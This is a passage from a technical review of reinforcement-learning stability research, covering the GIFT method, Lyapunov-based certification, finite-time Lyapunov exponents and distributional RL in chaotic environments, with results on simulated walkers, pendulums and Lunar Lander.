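The SAC policies kept most of their original reward or gained some. Walker Walk stayed at about 975 out of 1,000, and Walker Run fell from 759 to 735. On Humanoid Walk, the reward rose from 920 to 940. In one example from that task, the robot fell over under the original policy but stayed upright from the same starting position under the policy trained with GIFT. Young and Pugeault report an average gain of 9% on the humanoid tasks. Most of that gain comes from Humanoid Run, where the reward rose from 282 to 346, though the results varied widely between training runs.

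The results with PPO are much weaker. The largest reduction in the exponent is just over threefold, although Young and Pugeault write that GIFT reduces it by about a factor of ten for both algorithms. On Walker Walk the exponent rose by 16%, but the ranges over the training runs overlap. PPO used a discount factor of 0.995, which lowers the threshold to 0.005, and the exponent ended below that only on Humanoid Stand and Humanoid Walk.

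Those two low exponents have little practical value, because PPO had never learned the humanoid tasks. PPO's average reward was 84 on Humanoid Stand and 28 on Humanoid Walk, and GIFT lowered these to 13 and 4. A robot lying on the floor can have an exponent close to zero. GIFT keeps the best available trajectory as its reference, even if that trajectory fails at the task, so it needs a policy that already performs the task well.

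Young and Pugeault mention three other limits. The robot may not return to the reference if it starts far from the states seen when the reference was recorded. The reference may also pass through a region that is inherently unstable or where the actions have little effect. And if the observations omit important parts of the state, the robot can appear to follow the reference while the hidden parts diverge.

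They measured only the task reward and the response to tiny displacements, so we don't know whether the method helps against noisy sensors, hard shoves or changed physics. A heavier robot may be unable to follow a reference recorded from a lighter one. Training towards a single path could also be a disadvantage if something blocks it. When Ashlag and colleagues' agents faced blocked paths, they benefited from having learned several routes.

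### Lyapunov functions

An older way to prove that a robot reaches a chosen state is to find a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step. If a suitable one exists for the closed loop, the robot must approach the target. For the corrected leaning robot, $s^2$ is such a function, because halving the lean divides its square by four.

The proof also covers large displacements, as long as the robot starts within the region where the function is valid. The exponent describes only tiny displacements and doesn't measure where the robot ends up. It can be negative even when two copies of a robot converge to the same bad posture.

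Researchers usually train a neural network to act as the Lyapunov function. In Lyapunov-based Actor-Critic, which Young and Pugeault describe, the critic approximates this function and the policy learns to choose actions that reduce its value. Earlier Lyapunov methods often needed fresh data from the current policy. In *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, Gill and Constantiescu (2025) learn the function from data that other policies collected, which makes better use of each recorded step. They added it to SAC and PPO, and both performed better in simulations of an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor.

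Requiring a Lyapunov function to decrease at every step can be too strict. If a robot's distance from its target alternately grows by 50% and shrinks by 60%, it falls by 40% every two steps, but the distance is not a Lyapunov function. In *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) require a decrease only on average over several steps. They start from the policy's value function and train a network to correct it, which is easier than finding a suitable function from scratch. This let them certify policies for several standard simulated tasks. When they trained the policy and the function together, they could also certify a larger set of starting states than with the stricter rule.

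Such a proof has to cover every state in the region. With a black-box environment, recorded transitions can show that the function decreased at the sampled states, but not that it decreases at the states between them. The usual definition also assumes a single resting state, so it suits a balancing robot better than a walking one, which must keep moving.

### When sensitivity is useful

A good policy is sometimes sensitive to small differences. For example, two robots that start close together may pass a pillar on opposite sides. They separate quickly, but both avoid the pillar.

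Nasir and Zenati (2025) use this effect in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*. For each starting state on a grid, they compute a finite-time exponent, which measures how fast nearby trajectories separate over a fixed number of steps. In a small grid world with a wall, the average exponent next to the wall rose from 0.004 before training to about 0.1 after it. They interpret this increase as evidence that the agent had learned to steer away from the wall. A penalty that lowers the exponent everywhere would work against this behaviour.

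*SuPLE* (2024) rewards an agent for moving towards the most sensitive states it can find. In the pendulum task, this leads the agent to bring the pendulum upright, where a small push has a large effect. An uncontrolled pendulum is unstable there, but a policy that keeps correcting it can make the closed loop stable.

Nasir and Zenati also use low exponents to bound how far trajectories can separate. If no finite-time exponent in a convex region exceeds $\sigma$, the distance between two trajectories that start there can grow by a factor of at most $e^{\sigma T}$ in $T$ steps. For a policy that balances a pendulum, they find $\sigma = 0.7158$ over 20 steps, so the bound allows differences to grow by a factor of 1.65 million. To guarantee that two trajectories end within 0.05 of each other, they would have to start less than $3 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, which is far too small to be useful for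 a real sensor or motor.

The figure may be wrong, since Nasir and Zenati describe the map of exponents for this policy as low and flat. The pendulum's angle and speed also have limits, so two trajectories could separate by this factor only if they started less than about 0.00001 apart, much closer than the points of an ordinary grid. Twenty steps of this task last one second, so if 0.7158 is a rate per second, differences only double in that time, and the policy could tolerate an initial difference of about 0.02. Even then, the guarantee would rely on exponents at grid points and could miss a narrow region between them where trajectories separate rapidly.

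The method also revealed a fault in a published policy for Lunar Lander. Many simulated trajectories drifted into loops away from the landing pad, and the unintended destinations attracted the lander almost four times as strongly as the pad did. Nasir and Zenati varied only the lander's starting position and set its initial speed, angle and leg contacts to zero. A real approach would rarely begin that way, so the result shows that the policy can fail, but not how often.

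### Environments that stay chaotic

Some environments remain chaotic whatever the policy does. A small underwater robot, for example, can't calm an ocean current by choosing where to swim. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) therefore changes the learning algorithm and leaves the closed loop as it is. The critic predicts the whole probability distribution of future returns, rather than only the average as an ordinary critic does.

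They prove that this distribution is Lipschitz under Wasserstein distance if $\gamma K_P < 1$, where $K_P$ is the Lipschitz constant of the random transition dynamics under the same distance. They argue that randomness can keep $K_P$ small even when individual trajectories diverge, but acknowledge that this offers no advantage in a deterministic, fully observed environment, where $K_P$ is just the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics.

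Adding the same amount of Gaussian noise in every state doesn't help either. For the uncorrected leaning robot, the next-state distributions for two leans are then bell curves of the same shape, with centres 1.2 times as far apart as the leans. Their Wasserstein distance grows by the same factor, so $K_P$ is still 1.2. Some other kinds of randomness may lower it. Rudd-Jones and colleagues also note that the average of a Lipschitz distribution is itself Lipschitz, so the theorem doesn't make an ordinary value function any less smooth than the distribution. They expect the benefit to come from steadier training updates.

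The experiments compared QRDQN, which learns a distribution of returns, with DQN, which learns their average. On two small chaotic systems that the agent could stabilise, QRDQN had little or no consistent advantage. QRDQN did better than DQN in two simulated flows that stayed chaotic throughout training. But PPO learned about five times faster than either, and matched or beat QRDQN's final return in both flows. Rudd-Jones and colleagues attribute this to PPO's random actions, which average out the fine irregularities in the returns without making the flow less chaotic.
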